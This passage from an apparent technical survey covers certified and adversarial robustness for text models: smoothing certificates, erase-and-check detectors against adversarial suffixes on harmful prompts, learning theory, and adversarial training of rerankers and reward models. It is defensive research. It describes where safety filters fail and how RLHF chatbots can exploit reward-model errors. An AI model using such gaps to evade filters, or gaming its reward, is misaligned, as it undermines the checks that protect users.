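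CERT-ED had higher ordinary accuracy than RanMASK, which hides random words behind a mask symbol and certifies only replacements, on every dataset except AG News. The median certified radii were equal on four datasets, and on SatNews CERT-ED's was 8 and RanMASK's was 7. Because CERT-ED also covers insertions and deletions, its median certified set on SatNews holds at least 10⁵⁴ texts, compared with about 10⁴⁷ for RanMASK. CERT-ED was also about three times as fast.

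A radius of two word edits covers every single-character edit, since even deleting a space merges two words, which counts as one replacement and one deletion. On AG News, CERT-ED therefore certifies at least 43% of items against any one-character edit, while LipsLev certifies 38.8%. But LipsLev needs only one pass through a much smaller network, and its certificates do not depend on sampling.

Text-CRS, another smoothing method, certifies substitutions, insertions or deletions, but only one type at a time, so its guarantees do not cover an attacker who replaces one word and inserts another. Huang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, left Text-CRS out of their comparison for this reason. They say its certificates imply an edit-distance radius of zero for any text longer than two words. Their assessment does not affect the narrower guarantees for single types of edit.

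### Noise for synonym lists

If the adversary may only use listed synonyms, a certificate can cover changes to every word. SAFER, a 2020 method by Ye and colleagues, takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on copies of the text with randomly substituted words. Texts that differ only by permitted synonyms share many of these copies. But the random substitutions follow chains of synonyms, which can link words with unrelated meanings.

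Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, avoid random words altogether. Their method, CISS, first turns the text into a vector s(x) with a small convolutional network. It then adds normally distributed noise to that vector many times and lets BERT vote on the results. Two numbers decide whether a text gets a certificate:

- **How far the adversary can move the vector.** Interval bounds on the small network give a distance D such that ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖₂ ≤ D for every permitted x′.
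- **How far the vector can move before the vote might change.** For a vote share m above one half, this distance is σ·Φ⁻¹(m), where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The certificate holds if D is no larger than the second distance. With σ = 1 and m = 0.95, the vector can move up to 1.64 without changing the result of the vote. If the vector has 100 coordinates and synonyms can shift each by at most 0.1, D is 1 and the text is certified. Raising the maximum shift to 0.2 makes D equal to 2, so the text is no longer certified.

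This division of labour keeps the interval bounds out of BERT, where they would be too loose to be useful. It also avoids the difficulty with smoothing in a generator's latent space, because the network computes s(x′) from the altered text, as a deployed system would. Besides fitting the model to noisy copies, training adds a penalty whenever D comes within a set margin of the tolerated distance, which pushes the small network to place synonyms close together.

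Zhao and colleagues used the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues for all methods, with no limit on the number of swaps. The attack in the table is ASCC's search of the convex hull, with the result converted back into words:

| Method | Yelp, certified | Yelp, under attack | IMDB, certified | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional network | 83.8% | 84.5% | 68.6% | 74.8% |
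| SAFER | 80.6% | 80.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| CISS | 90.6% | 91.7% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB for interval bounds, more than the 68.6% reported by Zhao and colleagues. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues did not use a language model to remove implausible substitutes, so the adversary had more texts to choose from.

The SAFER figures also come from Zhao and colleagues, who developed the competing method, CISS. They found that SAFER's accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82% as they increased the noise to gain robustness, while CISS lost much less accuracy. A CISS certificate takes 30,050 noise samples and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

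### Certificates for large language models

For chatbots, the existing certificates mostly concern a detector that screens prompts before the chatbot answers. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* introduced erase-and-check, which uses deletion but no randomness. In the simplest version, the attacker adds up to k tokens to the end of a harmful request:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
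2. Erase the last token and run the filter again.
3. Continue until k tokens are gone.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter called any of these versions harmful.

If the attacker added at most k tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so the procedure flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original request as harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, could therefore measure certified accuracy by running the filter on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92% with the chatbot Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task. These figures hold for any k, because a larger k only adds versions to check.

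With up to 20 erased tokens, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts when Llama 2 was the filter and 98% when DistilBERT was. Each additional version that the filter checks can cause another false alarm. Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms for DistilBERT by including fragments of safe prompts in its training data.

The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 30-token prompt that may include up to six added tokens, the procedure needs at most 7 calls if the additions are at the end, 166 if they form one block anywhere, and 768,212 if they may be scattered. In experiments, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per safe prompt to cover six scattered tokens and 0.3 seconds to cover a block of 30. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions detected over 90% of attacked prompts when the additions were at the end, but without the guarantee.

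Erase-and-check can cover all of the roughly 10⁸⁹ possible 20-token endings to a request, but it doesn't cover prompts that replace even one word of the request itself. The guarantee can also force it to flag harmless prompts. If the filter flags "How do I get into a locked car?", the procedure must also flag the same question followed by "I left my keys inside".

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify detectors against replaced tokens instead. They alter each token with probability β, either by masking it or by swapping in a random one, and ask a language model whether the result is harmful. For masking, the guaranteed vote share after r replacements is

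m − 1 + βʳ

which is the RS-Del bound with β in place of p. For the same vote share m, random swaps give a certificate at least as strong at the noise levels used, and almost identical when the vocabulary is large.

With β = 0.1 and random swaps, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests. For a 20-token request and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a radius of 2 covers about 480 billion texts. All of them have 20 tokens, because the certificate does not cover insertions or deletions.

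The result depends on a very low threshold. The detector flags a prompt if the average harmfulness score of its noisy copies reaches 0.000046, or about one harmful verdict in 22,000. Even at this threshold, a two-token masking certificate at β = 0.1 requires harmful verdicts on slightly more than 99% of the copies. At a threshold of 0.1, even a one-token certificate would require harmful verdicts on all possible copies, which no finite sample can prove. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of their tests, the average radius fell to zero.

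They chose the threshold using harmless prompts from a standard benchmark, and acknowledge that this does not independently estimate false alarms. Certification used a million samples per request. Recalculating the random-swap certificates for 10,000 samples lowered the average radius in the same six tests from 1.63 to 1.37.

A second test added 20 copies of a padding string to each request and applied the noise to everything after the first ten tokens, with β = 0.25. A detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41. The radius counts replacements within the padded region, so it does not mean that the detector withstands any six-token suffix.

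### Why paraphrases remain outside

None of these certificates covers free paraphrase. An edit-distance ball large enough to include paraphrases also includes texts with the opposite meaning. With p = 0.95 and m = 0.95, for example, the RS-Del formula would certify 11 edits. Eleven edits can turn "the film was good" into any text of up to 11 words, so a classifier with this certificate would have to give every such text the same label.

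Chen and colleagues estimated how large a ball around a harmful request can be before it includes harmless ones. For each of their 50 requests, they counted the fewest tokens they would have to delete to remove the harmful meaning. The largest radius at which the label "harmful" can still be right throughout the ball is one less than this count, and this radius averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's radius of 2.02 is close to that limit, so a much larger radius would mostly certify false alarms. The count relies on their own judgement of each request.

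The masking bound has a related limit. If erasing K particular tokens removes the harmful meaning, a detector that judges meaning correctly will call at least βᴷ of the noisy copies harmless. Its vote share m is then at most 1 − βᴷ, and the guaranteed share after r replacements is at most βʳ − βᴷ, which is positive only if r is smaller than K. Chen and colleagues suggest adapting the noise to the importance of each token, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute tight certificates for such noise.

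Random paraphrases could replace random deletions as the noise. A language model would rewrite the text many times, and the base model would vote on the rewrites. The original and the attacker's version must lead to similar distributions of rewrites for the vote to survive. If m is 0.95 and v is 0.5, a total variation distance of up to 0.45 is safe. With deletion, the number of edits alone limits this distance. With a rewriting model, developers could try to estimate the distance for one pair of texts, but a certificate needs a limit that holds for every paraphrase an attacker might write.

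Zhao and colleagues tested CISS on rewritten text. They used a program to change the sentence structure and then substituted words. CISS's accuracy on Yelp was 80.7%, about ten points below its certified accuracy for word substitutions alone, while SAFER's was 67.1%. These results apply only to the rewrites that this program produced.

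## How much data robust learning needs for an arbitrary set

A model can withstand every permitted edit of its training texts and still fail on edits of new texts. In ordinary learning, a large enough sample closes the gap between training and new data for many classes of models, whatever the data look like. The question for robust learning is how large the sample must be when U(x) is an arbitrary set, with no distance or shape to rely on. (The risk bound for DAT leaves this open, because it compares two distributions of prompts for a fixed model.)

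*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) cites a 2018 finding by Schmidt and colleagues that, for images, robust error can rise sharply from training to test data even when ordinary error doesn't. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that, for a mixture of two normal distributions in d dimensions, ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √d / log d.

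### PAC learning and VC dimension

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning starts from a class H of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers, and examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A learning rule succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of its output is at most ε above that of the best classifier in H. The same sample size must be enough for every distribution. In the robust version, the risk is the share of examples x for which the classifier misclassifies at least one member of U(x).

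The VC dimension of H is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Suppose each classifier in H calls a review positive if it contains at least t favourable words, and the classifiers differ only in t. One review with three favourable words can get either label. But if one review has two favourable words and another has five, no value of t makes the first positive and the second negative, so the VC dimension is 1.

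In ordinary learning, H is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and choosing the classifier in H with the fewest training errors is then enough to learn it. A learning rule is called proper if it always outputs a member of H. Adversarial training is proper if H contains all networks of the chosen architecture.

### How a proper rule can fail

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro prove that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for every U, but that for some of these classes no proper learning rule succeeds. In those cases, minimising the robust training loss can bring it to zero and still leave a large robust risk, however many training examples there are.

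A small version of the counterexample has three positive reviews, A, B and C, and three classifiers. Each classifier labels everything positive except one altered text: the first fails on a variant of A, the second on a variant of B and the third on a variant of C. Only two of the three reviews ever occur, and the learner doesn't know which two. If the training sample contains only A, a proper rule should avoid the first classifier, but the sample gives no basis for choosing between the other two. Half the time, the chosen classifier fails on the other review that occurs. The average robust risk is therefore 25%, although one of the three classifiers has zero robust risk.

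The general version has 3m reviews, of which 2m occur, and each classifier fails on a different choice of m reviews. No two classifiers fail on the same altered text, so no pair of texts can get all four combinations of labels. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1. For any proper rule, there is a distribution on which its average robust risk is at least 25% when it is given m training examples. Combining the classes for all values of m gives one class that no proper rule can robustly learn from any number of examples.

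This can happen even when the perturbation sets are norm balls, as they can be in the counterexample. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) note in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that intervals on a line are enough. The outcome depends on the combination of class and perturbation set. They define a classifier's margin area as the inputs x for which some member of U(x) gets a different label from x. Proper learning works if the collection of these areas also has finite VC dimension.

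For finite sets of texts, the counterexample works only up to a limited sample size. Each review needs a separate variant for every classifier that fails on it, which comes to 245,157 variants when m = 8 and 1,562,275 when m = 9. If a text has 596,001 variants (twenty words, eight synonyms each, up to three changes), the construction defeats proper rules only on samples of up to 8 examples. With the 10³¹ variants of a typical IMDB review, the limit is 39. Infinite sets, such as convex hulls of word vectors, have no such limit.

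### A vote that succeeds

In the small example, a majority vote of the three classifiers labels every text positive, because at most one of them is wrong on any text. The vote has no robust risk, and it is improper, since no single classifier in the class behaves like it. The general method also uses a vote. If some classifier in H has zero robust risk, it works as follows:

1. Take every small group of training examples, with a group size proportional to the VC dimension, and find a classifier in H that is robustly correct on each group.
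2. Add every member of U(x) to the training data, with the label of x. This may give infinitely many texts, but the classifiers from step 1 divide them into finitely many types, according to which classifiers err. Keep one text of each type.
3. Give these texts weights and pick a classifier from step 1 whose weighted error is below one third. Raise the weights of the texts it gets wrong and repeat.
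4. Let the chosen classifiers vote. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of them are right on every text, including every altered one.

The vote also works on new examples because a small part of the sample determines it. Suppose c of the m training examples are enough to reconstruct the vote, and it makes no robust error on any of the m. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk is at most

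(c ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − c)

With c = 50, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 4.7%. The proof counts the ways to choose c examples and does not use the size or shape of U(x).

Robust learning requires about vc × vc* / ε examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here vc is the VC dimension and vc* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers that can produce every possible combination of answers as the input varies. For linear classifiers, vc* is proportional to vc, but in general it can be almost as large as 2^(vc+1), so with a VC dimension of 10, vc* could be as high as 2,047. If no classifier in H has zero robust risk, ε² replaces ε.

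Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical. Step 1 requires on the order of m^vc robust training runs, or 10⁴⁰ for 10,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10.

### Bounds for finite sets

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, assume that each input has at most k altered versions and make no assumption about distance. They prove that the number of examples needed is at most on the order of

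(vc × k log k + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The algorithm treats training as a game. The adversary keeps a distribution over the variants of each training text and shifts it towards the variants that the learner's classifiers get wrong. The learner responds with ordinary training on the weighted variants. After many rounds, the algorithm outputs a random choice among the learner's classifiers. For 10,000 texts with 596,001 variants each, the adversary would have to keep about 6 billion weights.

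The voting method needs far fewer examples for large k. Its dependence on k is log k × (log log k)³. With natural logarithms, the two factors are:

| Uncertainty set | Variants, k | k log k | log k × (log log k)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit to a 100-character string | 5,328 | 46,000 | 85 |
| Up to three synonym swaps in twenty words | 596,001 | 7.9 million | 230 |
| Any synonym swaps in a typical IMDB review | 10³¹ | 7 × 10³² | 5,500 |

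For a VC dimension of 100, ε = 0.1 and 596,001 variants, the first bound comes to about 79 billion examples and the second to 2.3 million. The vc × vc* bound does not depend on k and gives about 1 million if vc* is also 100. All three leave out constants, and the last two leave out further logarithms, so only large differences between them are meaningful. They are also upper bounds, so a particular problem may need far less data.

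The first bound also covers a learner that minimises the robust training loss, while the second covers only the vote. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper rules sometimes need a factor of at least log k, but left open whether any proper rule can avoid the factor of k log k.

### What determines learnability

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose H contains every classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary may replace any text with any other. Then only a classifier that gives every text the same label can be robust, and one example is enough to learn that label. A larger uncertainty set can therefore reduce the data needed, although here it also makes the classifier useless.

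In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) found a quantity that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable for a given U. They consider all labelled datasets of n examples that some classifier in H labels robustly. Two datasets are linked if they differ in a single example, the two versions of that example have opposite labels, and some altered text z could come from either. For instance, "the film was okay" might be an altered version of a positive review in one dataset and of a negative review in the other. A learner that has seen the other n − 1 examples and then receives z can't tell which dataset z came from, so whichever label it chooses is wrong for one of them.

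A learner amounts to a choice for every link. The new dimension, D, is the largest n for which, in some finite collection of datasets, every set of choices leaves at least one dataset with errors on at least a third of its examples. If some classifier in H has zero robust risk, learning needs at least on the order of D/ε examples, and at most that times logarithmic factors. The best choices also define a near-optimal learner. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected risk is at most four times what any other learner achieves with n.

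For linear classifiers and changes bounded by an ℓp norm, D is at most proportional to the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that, for arbitrary sets, D never exceeds a constant times the VC dimension. If they are right, the large vc* factor is unnecessary.

The same paper shows a weakness of standard adversarial training, which uses U(x) only for the training examples. Suppose the data contain many pairs of texts, one positive and one negative, with an ambiguous text between them. U makes the ambiguous text a variant of only one member of the pair, chosen by a coin toss. If a pair is missing from the sample, adversarial training has no information about the ambiguous text's label. A learner that can look up U for every text can determine the label without any training data. With m examples from 3m such pairs, any learner that uses only the perturbation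 sets of its training examples has an average robust risk of at least one sixth for some U. The 2019 vote has the same restriction. Randomised smoothing avoids it by using the perturbation set at prediction time.

### When only attacks are available

For paraphrases, a developer cannot list U(x) but can run a program that looks for rewrites the classifier gets wrong. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study learners that have access to U only through such a program. A perfect attacker takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns a misclassified member of U(x) or confirms that there is none.

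A simple method goes through the training examples repeatedly, attacks the current classifier on each one, and gives every successful attack to the learner as a new labelled example. It stops once the classifier withstands the attacker on every training example. The method needs on the order of L examples and L² calls to the attacker, where L is the Littlestone dimension of H, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force the best learner to make when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in H labels them all correctly.

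L can be much larger than the VC dimension. In the class that counts favourable words, an opponent can keep asking about the middle of the range where t might lie. If t is between 1 and 1,000, this forces about nine or ten mistakes. If t can be any real number, the opponent can force mistakes forever. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases, so the class with real-valued t is robustly learnable when U is known, but not from a perfect attacker alone, because that requires L to be finite. A more elaborate method needs only about vc × (vc*)² examples, but its number of calls can grow exponentially with these dimensions.

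Real attackers are imperfect, and the paper's guarantee for this case covers only future attacks by the same attacker, provided that attacker does not learn or adapt. For paraphrases, the guarantee would cover rewrites by the language model used in training but not by a stronger one. It therefore applies to robust accuracy under one attack, and it assumes that every rewrite should keep the original label.

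Developers who can update a deployed classifier can instead find the correct label and retrain each time an attack succeeds. Montasser and colleagues bound the total number of successful attacks in terms of L, even if the attacker knows the current classifier. The developers must notice each successful attack, which is easier for spam than for a harmful chatbot reply that nobody reports.

### Bit strings and the correct label of an altered input

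The results so far fix the label of x for the whole of U(x). Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use a different definition for strings of n bits, where the adversary may flip up to ρ bits. If c is the true labelling function and h the classifier, the two definitions of an error at x are:

- **Constant in the ball:** some z within ρ flips of x has h(z) ≠ c(x).
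- **Exact in the ball:** some z within ρ flips of x has h(z) ≠ c(z).

Under the second definition, a classifier should label "the film is not good" negative even when the adversary made it from "the film is now good". The true labelling function therefore has no robust risk, whereas under the first definition its risk can be 100%, for example when the label is the parity of the bits, since flipping any bit changes the label. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses the second definition because its learning problems have many inputs near the boundary between labels. The drawback is that the learner needs to know the true labels of altered inputs.

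Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, with this definition, hardly any class is robustly learnable for every distribution from a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, even if the adversary may flip only one bit. The only exceptions are classes that contain only one function, or two functions that disagree on every input.

The simplest case has two possible labelling functions. Suppose one bit records whether a review contains "excellent" and another whether it contains "recommend". The label equals one of these bits, but the two words always appear together in the data, so no sample can show which word determines the label. Both functions have zero ordinary error, but removing one word makes them disagree. If the true function is equally likely to be either, every learner has an expected robust risk of at least 50%.

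This is consistent with the 2019 theorem that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. With the label held fixed, any classifier that reads a single bit has 100% robust risk, because the adversary can always flip that bit. The theorem guarantees only a risk close to the best in the class, which here is 100%.

Even when the input bits are uniformly random, a simple class can be hard to learn robustly if the adversary is strong enough. A monotone conjunction is true only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Gourdeau and colleagues show that these functions are robustly learnable from polynomially many examples if and only if the number of bits the adversary can flip grows no faster than log n, where n is the length of the input. For example, a conjunction of 30 bits is true for about one random string in a billion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be negative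 and reveal nothing about the list. A classifier that always answers "false" has almost no ordinary error. But an adversary that can flip 15 bits can change 57% of strings into ones where the conjunction is true and the classifier is wrong.

A learner that can query the label of any string can identify the conjunction exactly, so it has no robust risk. For text, this corresponds to paying people to label altered examples instead of copying the original label. Gourdeau and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, some classes take too much computation to learn robustly even with such queries.

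### Large networks trained by gradient descent

The upper bounds in terms of VC dimension are all uninformative for a network that can fit every possible labelling of its n training inputs. By definition, its VC dimension is at least n, so the bounds guarantee success only with more than n examples. The same is true in ordinary learning, where such networks often do well on new data anyway, so a large bound is weak evidence that robust training will fail.

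The proper learning counterexample uses classifiers built for the purpose. Montasser and colleagues (2019) left open whether any interesting class of neural networks behaves this way, and they suggested trying ensembles. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) argues more generally for going beyond minimising the training loss. Whether a learner is proper also depends on how one defines the class. A vote of five networks is improper for the original architecture but proper for a larger one that contains five copies.

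None of these theorems shows that adversarial training of neural networks works. The positive results assume both an exact search of U(x) or a perfect attacker, and a learner that finds the best classifier in H. Gradient descent on a smooth loss guarantees neither. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues wrote that it was not known whether adversarial training generalises even to new attacks found by the same PGD search.

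The result about "excellent" and "recommend" applies to gradient descent because it holds for every rule that learns only from the sample. A pretrained language model also has information from other texts in which the two words appear separately, and these theorems don't model that advantage.

Testing a finished model needs much less data than the bounds for training suggest. If the test examples are new and the worst case over each U(x) is known, the measured robust risk is an average of zeros and ones. With 1,000 test examples, it is within 4.3 percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence, whatever the VC dimension or the size of U(x). This margin applies to the 74.2% certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues measured on 1,000 reviews. With the 40 requests common in chatbot tests, the margin is 21 points.

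## Whether robustness to one set carries over to another

A guarantee for U(x) also covers every subset of U(x), but nothing outside it. A certificate for two word edits therefore covers every single-character edit, but not a paraphrase that changes five words. When two sets partly overlap, a guarantee for one covers only the shared part of the other, and only experiments can show how the model behaves on the rest.

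Guarantees for two sets cover their union, but not combinations of the two changes. If one set allows a typo in "the film was good" and the other allows a synonym, the union contains "the flm was good" and "the film was fine", but not "the flm was fine". For the linear classifier with w = (2, −1), moving each coordinate by up to 0.1 lowers the margin by at most 0.3, and moving the coordinates by a total of up to 0.2 (an L1 ball) lowers it by at most 0.4. An input with a margin of 0.5 withstands either change alone, but the two together can lower the margin by 0.7.

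### Training on a union of sets

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter train image classifiers against L-infinity, Euclidean and L1 balls at once. On CIFAR-10 the radii are 0.03, 0.5 and 12, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and none of these balls contains another. They compare three training methods:

- MAX runs a separate PGD search in each ball and trains on the result with the highest loss.
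- AVG runs the same searches and trains on all three results.
- Multi steepest descent (MSD) runs a single search. At each step it tries one move for each norm, projects each result onto its own ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss.

The worst loss over a union of sets is the largest of the worst losses over each set. MAX would therefore find the true maximum if its separate searches were exact, so MSD can do better only because real searches are inexact. AVG can increase the loss on one set while reducing it on the others. For example, an update that changes the losses on three sets from 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0 to 0.1, 0.2 and 2.5 lowers their sum from 2.9 to 2.8 but raises the worst loss.

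These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10. An image counts in the last column only if the model classified it correctly under every attack:

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | Euclidean | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Euclidean only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
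| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Training on the union caused only a small loss of robustness here. MSD lost 2.7 points against L-infinity attacks compared with the model trained only on those, and it gained 2.7 points against Euclidean attacks. The loss was much larger on MNIST, where accuracy under L-infinity attacks was 90.3% with L-infinity training alone and 62.7% with MSD. But the L-infinity model withstood all attacks on only 3.7% of images, compared with 58.4% for MSD.

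The simpler methods, MAX and AVG, were unreliable. MAX did better than AVG on MNIST (42.1% against 34.9% accuracy under all attacks) but worse on CIFAR-10. Many of their MNIST models had masked gradients, meaning that an attacker could no longer use the gradient to find damaging changes. Nearly all the models in the search for good training settings kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient-based attacks alone, but a gradient-free attack lowered their accuracy sharply. MAX exceeded 40% accuracy in only a tenth of the settings tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

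MAX and AVG carry over to text directly, with one search for typos and another for synonyms. MSD does not carry over directly because it needs a projection that is quick to compute. A search that takes the best typo or synonym at each step soon reaches "the flm was fine", which contains both kinds of edit and so is outside the union. The developer must then keep the searches separate or accept a larger set. Similarly, DualAT trained on rewrites and embedding changes separately, while MixAT combined them.

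### Transfer between attacks on text

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) measured transfer on three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages relevant to a query, rerankers sort those passages more carefully, and reward models rate a chatbot's replies. Failure is easy to define for all three because an attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage ranks first or a rejected reply outscores the preferred one.

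Three of the attacks edit the text over up to 512 steps each, with 256 candidates per step. One makes random changes to characters and words, one uses HotFlip, and one takes replacement words from a language model. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all. A fifth, used only for retrievers and rerankers, inserts the query into an irrelevant passage.

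Training against random edits, HotFlip and inserted sentences makes one change to each text and penalises the model if the changed text scores higher than the original. PGD training takes one gradient step on the embeddings. Paraphrase training pushes a text and its paraphrase towards the same score. The combined method leaves out paraphrases, applies PGD throughout and picks one of the other changes at random for each text, so it resembles AVG more than MAX.

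The first three columns of results show the average number of edits that the attack needed, with failures counted as 512. Ordinary performance is ranking quality for the reranker and agreement with human preferences for the reward model:

| Model | Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence succeeds | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
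| | Random edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| | HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| | PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| | Insertion | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| | Paraphrase | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 62.3 |
| | Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.3% | 63.3 |
| | Random edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.8% | 63.0 |
| | HotFlip | 226 | 258 | 76 | 2.0% | 63.2 |
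| | PGD | 148 | 123 | 66 | 2.0% | 63.3 |
| | Insertion | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% | 63.4 |
| | Paraphrase | 128 | 118 | 61 | 2.2% | 62.7 |
| | Combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% | 62.9 |

Robustness carried over well between different kinds of local edit. After training on random edits, which can be generated without gradients, HotFlip attacks on the reranker and the reward model took about 70% to 90% more edits. Robustness did not carry over reliably between edits and insertions. Training on insertions nearly eliminated the reranker's failures on inserted sentences but left it slightly weaker against random edits and HotFlip. In the reward model, insertion training also improved robustness to edits, and by more than PGD training did.

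Training on paraphrases helped little, but this is weak evidence about paraphrases themselves, because they were generated by a language model without a search for ones that caused failures, and none of the five attacks used paraphrasing.

The best models still failed often. Random edits eventually succeeded in 62.7% of cases against the combined reward model, and language-model swaps in 97.0%. HotFlip always succeeded against the retriever, even after combined training, though that training raised the average number of edits it needed from 16 to 24. Tamber and colleagues also tested reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, that to their knowledge had no adversarial training. The 3-billion model was generally the most robust, and inserted sentences succeeded more often against larger models, so neither size nor ordinary accuracy ensured robustness.

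In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, so it can act as an adversary by finding replies that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and with a combined one, using two strengths of penalty for drifting from the original model. A language-model judge then compared the chatbots' replies to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. With the weaker penalty, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

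Both differences are small but statistically significant. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the original model, as we would expect if they exploited fewer errors in the reward. A more strongly trained reward model had a higher ordinary loss than the undefended one but produced a better chatbot, so its advantage probably came from robustness rather than better ordinary scoring.

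### A benchmark of text defences

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared defences that need no synonym lists. They trained BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and a newer embedding model on film reviews, paraphrase detection and textual inference. They also trained RoBERTa on commonsense questions. On most tasks they attacked the models with both TextFooler and TextBugger, and they used whole test sets instead of the usual small samples.

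PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT search for harmful embedding changes. The other methods alter only the loss. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling far below a set level, and label smoothing moves some of the target probability to the wrong labels. High-temperature training divides the model's scores by 10 before computing the loss. These are the results for RoBERTa on SST, with training time relative to ordinary training:

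| Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1 |
| PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 95.0% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 1.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 94.5% | 23.5% | 52.5% | 1.2 |
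| High temperature | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1 |
| High temperature, adjusted | 94.8% | 48.9% | 59.9% | 1.1 |

The embedding searches again gave little robustness to word swaps, while high-temperature training seemed to give a lot with almost no drawback. Wang and Lin's adjusted version adds half the entropy of the model's prediction to the temperature. With two labels the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. That change is very small for a gain of three points, which may partly be variation between training runs.

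The advantage was much smaller on the commonsense questions. On one of the two collections, accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% after ordinary training, 59.2% after high-temperature training, 62.3% with TAVAT and 63.0% with the adjusted version.

### Extreme confidence as false robustness

High-temperature training can produce the same illusion that inflated DDi's results. A model trained with its scores divided by 10 has to make those scores larger to reach a low loss. Without the division at test time, its probabilities become extreme.

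Suppose the correct label leads by 4 points, and a word swap would reduce the lead to 3. The correct label's probability falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so an attack can detect the swap's effect. If all scores are ten times as large, the lead falls from 40 to 30, and both probabilities round to 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The attack then detects no change, although the swap still moves the text a quarter of the way to the decision boundary.

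Without any retraining, Raina and colleagues changed an ordinary DeBERTa classifier only by making its probabilities more extreme. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, and calibration brought it back to 17.8%. The overconfidence had largely disrupted the attack's ranking of which words matter, and the rankings for the ordinary and overconfident versions had an average correlation of only 0.29.

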